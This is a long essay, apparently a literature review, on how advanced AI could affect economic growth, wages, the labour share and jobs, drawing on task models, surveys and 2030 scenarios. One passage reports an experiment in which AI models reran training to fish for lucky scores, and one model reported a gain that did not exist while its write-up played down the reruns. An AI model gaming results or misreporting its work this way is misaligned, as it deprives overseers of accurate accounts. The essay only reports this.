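Automating production strengthens the research loop, because each improvement in technology then raises output, and so the number of computers. Trammell and Korinek give a simple version of the condition for an economy where AI does all the research and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in production is 1. Growth becomes explosive if *r* exceeds the labour share. With a labour share of two-thirds, neither 1/3 nor 3/5 is enough, though 3/5 comes close. If automation pushed the labour share below a third, even Bloom's estimate would be enough.

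Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to many research sectors, where progress in one helps the others. Better software helps chip designers, for instance, and better chips help programmers. Growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

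A singularity here means that output becomes infinite at a specific date. That is physically impossible, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit the model leaves out. The simulation is also simple, and its conclusion that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion holds only if AI learns new tasks fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own. It gives about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. Making more chips has the highest probability but requires factories, so that loop would probably take the longest to get going.

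Research also has bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task model to research and calculates how much research a fixed number of people could do with unlimited computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as for the whole economy. If AI did half of all research tasks, research could go at most four times as fast, and if it did 90 percent, at most 100 times as fast. Making AI researchers cheaper to run raises output only up to that limit. To raise the limit, AI has to learn the tasks that people still do.

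Trammell and Korinek describe three other factors that could slow growth. Some experiments have to happen in sequence, so beyond some point, adding researchers may not speed up research. AI systems may also need data that only real economic activity generates, such as records of how people do their jobs, and the supply of this data would grow no faster than the economy. Finally, companies invest in research because a new product earns profits until a rival improves on it. If rivals caught up within weeks, a company might not recover its costs, and would then do less research.

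### The case for modest growth

Economists who expect AI to have a small effect on growth can point to the history of computing. Chips have become about twice as efficient every 18 months, a million-fold improvement over 30 years, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. The bottleneck example shows how this can happen. Calculation became almost free, but firms still needed people for nearly everything else.

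Whether AI will be different depends on whether it can take over those other tasks. According to Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Charles Jones, in work from 2026, treats explosive growth and growth limited by bottlenecks as alternative futures, both possible under the same basic model.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. Calculations like his multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the savings it brings there. For instance, if tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy became 15 percent cheaper, total productivity would rise by 0.75 percent. Acemoglu considers most of the tasks that AI could currently affect either low in value or not yet reliably automatable. He arrives at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which also lists several other estimates:

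- The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will make US GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.
- OECD researchers expect 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year over ten years, in countries where many jobs are exposed to AI.
- Aghion and Simon Bunel expect total factor productivity to grow by an extra 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

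Ruan traces the gap between the forecasts to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how well they substitute for each other, how fast AI spreads, how firms reorganise around it and whether it speeds up innovation. Rival schools of economics don't fully explain the gap, since Aghion also co-wrote the task model in which growth can become explosive. The forecasts could both be right, because Acemoglu estimates what a limited set of AI uses would save over about a decade, while models of explosive growth cover what would happen once machines can do nearly everything.

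The low forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what much more capable AI would do. Aghion and Bunel, for example, rely on a study of which tasks GPT-4, a 2023 model, could help with. Their approach is better suited to the next few years, when firms will still be working out how to use the AI they have.

Economic statistics don't yet show a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek find that growth isn't rising and that computers aren't taking over a rapidly growing share of the capital stock. They add that these statistics might give little warning of an explosion that began in AI research. Tests of AI's ability to do research should provide an earlier signal.

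### How much AI research AI can do

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude had done that 26 percent without help, the task model with an elasticity of 0.5 implies that research could go at most 1.8 times as fast.

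Independent tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research tasks than at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training AI models. The benchmark was a technique, recently published by human researchers and unseen by either model, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

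GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent before Epoch AI corrected for how much it slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. A company that relied on such results would need people to check all of them, and this checking would become a bottleneck.

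Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it, so generating ideas isn't the only difficulty. But the experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds, in two case studies, that AI agents make progress mainly where success is easy to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) looks at a task of that kind, making a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned researchers to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. They were 1.8 times as fast, which is a large gain between two models on the kind of task where AI is strongest.

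Ordinary office work can be a harder test for AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. But these weaknesses may not last. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this conclusion as a reluctant one.

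### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth for 2045 to 2049, both overall and in the survey's "rapid" scenario, where AI can do most human tasks by 2030 at no greater cost than people. The last column shows the typical range the respondents gave for that scenario.

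| Group | Overall forecast | Rapid progress | Range for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Expert forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical economist therefore expects machines that can do most human work to raise growth by only one percentage point. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 3.5 percent corresponds to automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, a modest pace for such capable technology. The economists say their overall forecasts stay close to past trends because of slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the way earlier technologies affected the economy. These could also hold growth back after rapid progress, but they would explain a delay of years or even decades better than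 growth that was still modest 20 years after the machines arrived.

About 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, so the results may not represent their professions well. The survey also closed in February 2026, before much of the evidence on automated research was available. At that time, Claude was leading less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research, by the company's estimate.

The employment forecasts are less reassuring than the growth forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. The survey attributes about half of that decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

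## Why labour's share of income can fall while wages rise

A warning that AI will hurt workers can mean that wages will fall, that labour income will fall, or that the labour share will fall. A wage is one person's pay. Labour income is the pay of all workers together, so it also depends on how many people have jobs.

Suppose 100 people work in a small economy, and AI then triples its output:

| | Output | People in work | Average wage | Labour income | Labour share |
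|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million | 60% |
| Only the labour share falls | $30 million | 100 | $90,000 | $9 million | 30% |
| Labour income falls too | $30 million | 50 | $90,000 | $4.5 million | 15% |
| Wages fall as well | $30 million | 100 | $40,000 | $4 million | 13% |

If only the labour share falls, every worker can buy half as much again as before, even though workers' share of income has halved.

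According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026), the US labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and the fall helped to raise wages. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, and automation lowers the labour share while raising output per worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that when the US labour share fell by 1 percent (from 60 to 59.4 percent, say), output per worker rose by about 3.4 percent, so the average wage rose by about 2.4 percent. By this estimate, the falling share produced about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

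For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and automation that pushes the share below that level makes workers poorer. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If the labour share fell because companies gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay, workers would be worse off. The data also come from decades when machines could do only some of what people do.

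### If compute could do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if machines could do everything. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work, where computers would control robots. But an AI therapist, for example, might need so much compute to make up for not being human that it would not be worth running. He also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

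Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is what the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is everything else, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. If only people did a piece of bottleneck work, it would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until automating it was worth the compute. Firms therefore eventually automate all bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people.

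At that point a worker's contribution is the compute that he or she saves. If it takes 5 units of compute to do a bookkeeper's job, hiring a bookkeeper frees 5 units for other uses, which is the same as having 5 more units. Total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + human work measured in compute),

where Q is the supply of compute and A is the output that each unit produces. Before AGI, workers and machines multiplied each other's output, so more machines made each worker more valuable. Now their contributions just add up.

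Suppose 100 workers can each replace 5 units of compute, and each unit produces $10,000 of output a year:

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 4,500 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 49,500 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

No employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $50,000, because 5 units of compute would do the job for that price. If one employer paid less, another could profit by hiring the bookkeeper away. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Because wages are capped in this way while output can grow without limit, labour's share of income tends to zero.

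Restrepo gives rough figures for how far labour's share could fall. The world's computers could together perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, and can now perform about 10²¹. Based on estimates for the human brain, he assumes that matching one person's work takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. By that measure, the world's 8 billion people have thousands to millions of times as much computing power as its machines. If compute doubled every ten months, the recent pace for Nvidia's AI chips, machines would catch up in roughly 11 to 19 years. Ten years after that, the labour share could be no more than about 0.02 percent, provided that AGI existed by then. This conclusion would hold with far less compute than the 10⁵⁴ operations a second that Restrepo cites as a long-run estimate. Even if AI needed a thousand times as much compute as a brain to do the same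 job, machines would catch up only about eight years later.

Wages can rise in an economy where AI does research, which Restrepo also considers, because better technology keeps raising the output of each unit of compute. A worker who saves 5 units of compute therefore saves something more valuable every year. Suppose that compute grows by 30 percent a year, and that it takes three doublings of research effort to double technology, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy. In Restrepo's formulas, technology and wages then grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 40 percent. Wages double about every seven years, while labour's share of income shrinks by roughly a quarter every year.

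### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can ice 100 cakes or complete 100 tax returns, while a baker can ice 10 cakes or complete one tax return. To ice 10 cakes, the robot gives up 10 tax returns, while the baker gives up only one. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense to leave some cakes to the baker.

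An hour of the baker's work saves a tenth of an hour of robot time. If robot time costs $200 an hour, the baker can earn $20, and if it costs $2, the baker can earn 20 cents. So comparative advantage means the baker has something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

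In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs if robot time stays expensive because something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Examples include a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres use. This is a real possibility, but companies have strong reasons to remove such limits.

A wage of twenty cents an hour might still be good if robots made everything else cheap too. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of a shoemaker who competes with machines. The price of shoes falls, so the shoemaker earns less, but other prices also fall, and an hour of shoemaking may buy more than before. Whether workers are better off therefore depends on the prices of things that AI can't make cheaper.

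### How wages could collapse

Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding more workers into those tasks. Building more machines helps workers as long as some tasks still require people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) therefore treats wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

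In one example, an economy has ten times as much machine capacity as human labour, and different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Wages rise to nearly seven times their original level as machines become able to do about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, returning to their original level when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. By then, output is 11 times its original level, and workers receive an eleventh of it. The economy still needs people for 9 percent of tasks, but there are so many workers to do them that an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

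Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2 percent a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

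When wages collapse, they fall by nearly two-thirds from their starting values. In the two AGI scenarios, they stay at that level while output grows by 18 percent a year. In the bout-of-automation scenario, they recover because owners eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again.

These simulations leave out improvements in technology other than automation. When Korinek and Suh add AI that does research, wages start rising again after the collapse, as in Restrepo's version with research. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that labour income near full automation depends on how fast the set of human tasks shrinks and how fast AI raises productivity, both of people at those tasks and of the whole economy. If the set halves, the productivity gains together have to double labour income per remaining task to keep total labour income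 level.

Society could choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". Governments could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, doing this to maximise wage growth would prevent the collapse, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

Restrepo argues, more reassuringly, that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than before it, because they could always move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way if that paid better. But he compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where machines already do 61 percent of tasks, and workers earn more because of it. Workers who wanted to re-create that economy would need its machines, and in the simulations the cost of renting a machine roughly triples once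 AGI can run it without workers. Restrepo's argument is therefore convincing only for workers who own their tools or can still get them cheaply.

Owners can build more machines when machines become expensive, but they can't build more land. Restrepo accepts that a no-AGI zone would have to compete with AI for land and energy, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. A rise in that sum doesn't guarantee a gain for a worker who rents a flat and owns no land.

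In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) thinks this competition could eventually leave people unable to live on their wages. Suppose that land receives 10 percent of income, and that the numbers of workers and machines both double, with AI counted among the workers. Because the amount of land stays the same, output rises only by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.87, so output per worker and the wage both fall by 7 percent. Korinek and Suh find that adding a fixed resource of this size makes wages peak after about 10 years even in their business-as-usual scenario.

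Better technology can make up for this. A 7 percent improvement with every doubling would be enough, or about 3 percent if 5 percent of income went to natural resources, slightly more than now. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

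When progress finally slows, AI would compete with people for the same land, which can grow food or hold solar panels and computers. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would starve and labour would become scarcer. AI doesn't need food, so it could keep working at wages on which people would starve.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year figure can't depend much on the limits of technology, which he considers far away. It would make more sense as a guess about a shortage of physical capital. Companies could copy AI workers much faster than they could build railways and factories, so workers might not have enough to work with. Wages below subsistence wouldn't necessarily mean starvation, since people could also live on dividends,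 welfare or charity.

### Why workers might want AI to be much better than they are

AI Frontiers argues more hopefully that automation is good for workers if the machines vastly outperform them. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers were in agriculture. Today fewer than 2 percent are, and real income per worker is about 25 times as high. Harvesting machines were so much better than people that food became cheap, and people spent the money they saved on things that other workers produced. Corn now costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, and much of the difference pays for transport, processing and retail, where companies still need people.

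Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with an AI system. If the system costs $49,000 a year, customers save at most $1,000, and almost all of the clerk's old wage goes to the system's owner. If it costs $500, competition can save customers up to $49,500, which they can spend on things that still need workers. The clerk loses the job in both cases, but only the cheaper system creates much demand for other people's work.

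This effect can be strong. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two groups of tasks in the previous section, making group A ten times as plentiful would raise group B's share of spending from 50 to 91 percent. If machines do group A and people do group B, better machines increase the labour share.

This argument is compatible with Restrepo's because it describes an earlier stage, when people still do some bottleneck tasks. Restrepo assumes that they eventually do none. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that workers would receive only a tiny share of income under full automation, but considers full automation far off. Its argument also doesn't rule out the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which can happen while people still have tasks of their own if too many workers compete for them.

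### Goods that need a person

Even if machines could do every task, people might keep paying for human-intrinsic goods such as live music. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, asks whether this could keep the labour share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a consumer whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. This consumer doesn't care very much about human services. Even an unlimited amount of them adds only 1 to u, whereas machine-made goods can add 10.

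In a competitive market, prices are proportional to how much satisfaction one more unit brings, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives spending, so

labour share = L e^−L / (L e^−L + 10K e^−K).

If L stays at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow, the results are:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share | Machine-made goods that one unit of human work buys |
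|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

As machine-made goods become more plentiful, people get tired of them, and prices for these goods fall faster than quantities rise. Human services stay scarce and keep their value. Workers end up with almost all of the income, and their wages buy about 8,000 times as many machine-made goods as before.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, has collected evidence that people value human involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for AI-generated art. He also describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

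Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists and many local services as well as artists. He expects it to grow because people want different things as they get richer. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Imas thinks labour's share of income may well shrink, but that demand for human involvement will keep it well above zero.

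### Why machines might still receive most of the income

Trammell himself doubts that human-intrinsic goods will keep the labour share high. His example has only two goods and assumes that people quickly tire of the machine-made one. He explains in the rest of the Forethought essay why that assumption is likely to fail.

Like people, minerals, natural beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce, and a company can use a patent to keep its product scarce. Any of these could take a growing share of spending for the same reason that human services do in the example. Mining currently makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

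People also buy some goods to outdo each other. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper and both sides in a lawsuit buy ten times as much of it, they spend as much as before. Spending on weapons could even take a growing share of income if the country with the largest arsenal is almost certain to win.

Some wants are very hard to satisfy. People might keep paying for more years of life, or for research that leads to new products. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would always have a use for more machines. People with such wants would also save more than others, so they could end up owning most of the wealth, and the economy would increasingly produce what they wanted.

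Time is limited too. Most people would decline a free ticket to a dull film because they have better ways to spend two hours. If machine-made entertainment were much better than a concert in every way except for lacking a human performer, people might skip even a free concert. Human performers might then earn nothing, however scarce they were. The argument is weaker for nursing, because a patient has to spend the time receiving care anyway, though the patient may still prefer a machine if it is the better nurse.

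Trammell's most persuasive reason is that inventors keep creating new things to want, such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, knowing of neither, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. Trammell represents new goods by replacing the first part of the formula with N(1 − e^−K/N), where N rises as they appear. If N grows as fast as K and L stays at 1, the labour share is 1/(1 + K). It falls from 50 percent when K is 1 to 9 percent when K is 10 and 1 percent when K is 100. This is the opposite of the earlier result, even though the preference for human services hasn't changed.

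Some evidence suggests that this has been happening. Trammell and Imas both cite a study by Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods. Imas takes this as a sign that growth will increase demand for human work. But Hubmer also finds that the US labour share has fallen as the country has got richer, because technology created new uses for capital faster than people shifted their spending toward labour. This favours Trammell's view. However, customers have so far mostly paid for workers because machines couldn't do the job, so past spending is weak evidence of how much they value human work for its own sake.

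The two economists discussed their disagreement in a conversation with Patel in June 2026. Imas argued that doctors are a better example than singers or ballerinas of workers whom customers might pay for a human touch. AI might do nearly everything in a doctor's job except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them, and the job would survive if patients would pay more for a person to do that part. He also pointed out that workers have kept around 60 percent of income through two centuries of automation, and that some researchers attribute even the recent decline to changes in accounting. In his view people differ from horses, which were only a means of producing something else, but he accepted that this difference would protect jobs only if customers value human involvement strongly enough and in enough occupations.

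Trammell expected human-intrinsic goods to remain a small part of the economy, though he said it could go either way. Imas declined to forecast because economists lack the data. He wants researchers to ask people how much more they would pay for a service if a person did a particular part of it. Patel objected that researchers can't ask people about fully automated goods that don't exist yet, such as a drug that keeps making them healthier, and Trammell expects those goods to take most of the spending.

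## What a fast transition could cost workers

Even if people end up with good jobs in an AI economy, they could lose a lot during the transition. Suppose a country has a million bookkeepers and 3 percent of them retire each year. If AI eliminates 2 percent of bookkeeping jobs a year, employers don't have to dismiss anybody. If it eliminates 20 percent, they have to dismiss about 170,000 people in the first year. The occupation may eventually shrink to the same size either way, but if it shrinks quickly, 50-year-olds have to change careers instead of young people choosing different ones from the start.

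Workers' losses depend on how fast work disappears compared with how fast people can move to other work. More capable AI would probably raise growth and eliminate jobs at the same time, so faster growth could come with larger losses for some workers.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that companies will adopt AI quickly. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people think, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Business adoption of AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent. The economist Ben Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own workplaces to the whole economy. Slow adoption would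 give workers more time to adjust, but it would also slow growth, so the losses and the gains would shrink together.

The harm to workers also depends on AI reducing employment in the occupations it affects, which might not happen. If lawyers can write a contract in half the time, and clients respond to the lower price by ordering twice as many, the lawyers are as busy as before. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the company's research questioned whether the affected occupations would shrink at all.

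The harm from a fast transition depends partly on how much trouble displaced workers have finding other work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job each month between 2010 and 2019, so the labour market can absorb many displaced workers. But most people go back to similar work. Among unemployed people who found a job, only 10 percent of managers and professionals and 28 percent of sales and office workers left "cognitive" occupations, the category that covers both groups. If AI affected the whole category at once, far more people would have to leave it.

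The harm to workers would be much smaller if the winners compensated the losers, which a richer country could afford to do. Governments could also slow the transition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, policymakers will need to consider the pace of its rollout and encourage firms to manage displacement gradually.

### Three scenarios for 2030

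Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, built a model to estimate how large the losses could be in the United States. It puts 62 percent of the workforce in a cognitive group, which includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers and clerks. Everyone else, including builders, cooks and drivers, does work that AI can't do in the model. Without AI, the model has GDP growing by 2 percent a year, workers receiving 60 percent of income and unemployment staying at 3.8 percent.

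The paper describes three possible futures without saying how likely each one is. These are the main assumptions for 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of human work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
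| Share of AI use that is automation, not augmentation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| A cognitive worker's chance of getting a job in the other group, relative to someone already in it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The researchers estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human work, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario requires that 1.4 percent to grow twentyfold in three and a half years.

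In the model, employers need fewer people for cognitive tasks as AI takes them over. They don't replace everyone who quits, and they lay off some workers. Pay for cognitive work also falls, but slowly. Each year it closes half of the gap to the level at which nobody would be out of work because of AI. People who lose their jobs look for work in both groups.

The tasks that AI can't do become more valuable, because tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. For instance, if engineers finish their designs in half the time, builders have more to build. Employers raise pay and advertise more jobs in the occupations that rely on these tasks, but filling those jobs takes time.

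| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no-AI path | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
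| Other wages, compared with no-AI path | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the 1990s internet boom, yet unemployment stays low by historical standards. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and total unemployment is higher than its peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. GDP is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is a quarter smaller, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. The total earnings of cognitive workers fall by about as much as those of other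 workers rise.

The three scenarios differ little until 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how rapidly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

These results fit the argument that faster growth means larger losses, but they don't prove it, because the scenarios differ in more than speed. In the extreme scenario, AI also stops creating new cognitive tasks, and displaced workers' chances of changing groups are about three-quarters lower than in the modest one. The researchers reasonably assume that switching would be harder if a large part of the workforce were trying to do it at once, but nobody has measured how much harder.

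### Why the supply of capital matters so much

In the extreme scenario, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, average wages rise or fall depending on how quickly the economy can add capital, especially computers. While computers are scarce, companies bid up their price, and the computers' owners receive most of what automation saves.

The researchers express this as the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. Their main version uses 3. The table shows the extreme scenario at other values, with everything compared with the no-AI path:

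| Elasticity of capital supply | Capital stock | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +33.5% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +56.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +67.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +82.2% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high value because companies can build data centres in a year or two with money from all over the world. That value is probably still too optimistic for the extreme scenario. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of national output, so increasing it by 56 percent would mean adding capital worth almost two years of US output in about three and a half years. On the no-AI path, the economy invests about a quarter of its output each year, mostly to replace what wears out. Investment would have to more than triple. If it didn't, AI would spread more slowly, or wages would do worse than in the main version, or both.

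Workers can also lose income in a milder transition. In one variation, AI is as capable, widespread and productive as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its use is automation and no new tasks appear. Workers find it as hard to switch as in the extreme scenario, and the elasticity of capital supply is 1. GDP ends up 7.2 percent higher than it would without AI, but total labour income is about 7 percent lower.

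Slow pay adjustment protects the wages of cognitive workers who keep their jobs, but it puts more people out of work. Companies rarely cut the pay of people they keep, whereas people who lose a job and find another typically take a cut of 10 to 20 percent. If cognitive pay in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay closed only a tenth of the gap to its fully adjusted level each year, it would be 2.8 percent above the no-AI path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

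### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

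The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. A displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job, compared with three in normal times. Opinions varied widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent expecting that it never would.

When the researchers put each person's answers into their model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent. But the survey didn't ask people to forecast GDP or unemployment, and the researchers took the inputs the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks, from the substantial scenario.

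People also gave much lower estimates for their own work. The median cognitive worker thought AI would be able to do tasks making up 27 percent of their working hours by 2030, whereas the answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. If the lower figure is right, AI will be able to affect about 17 percent of all human work in 2030, less than in the modest scenario.

### What the scenarios leave out

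The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason builders and drivers do so well in it. If robots could do their jobs too, displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into, and the 34 percent wage gain might disappear.

In the model, everyone within a group earns the same wage, so a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced electrician. This understates the losses. The model also excludes politics. Opposition to data centres, for example, might slow the transition, though it would also make capital scarcer.

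The model also leaves out recessions. As Nolan points out, it calculates how much the economy can produce but not whether anyone can buy that output.

### Engels' pause

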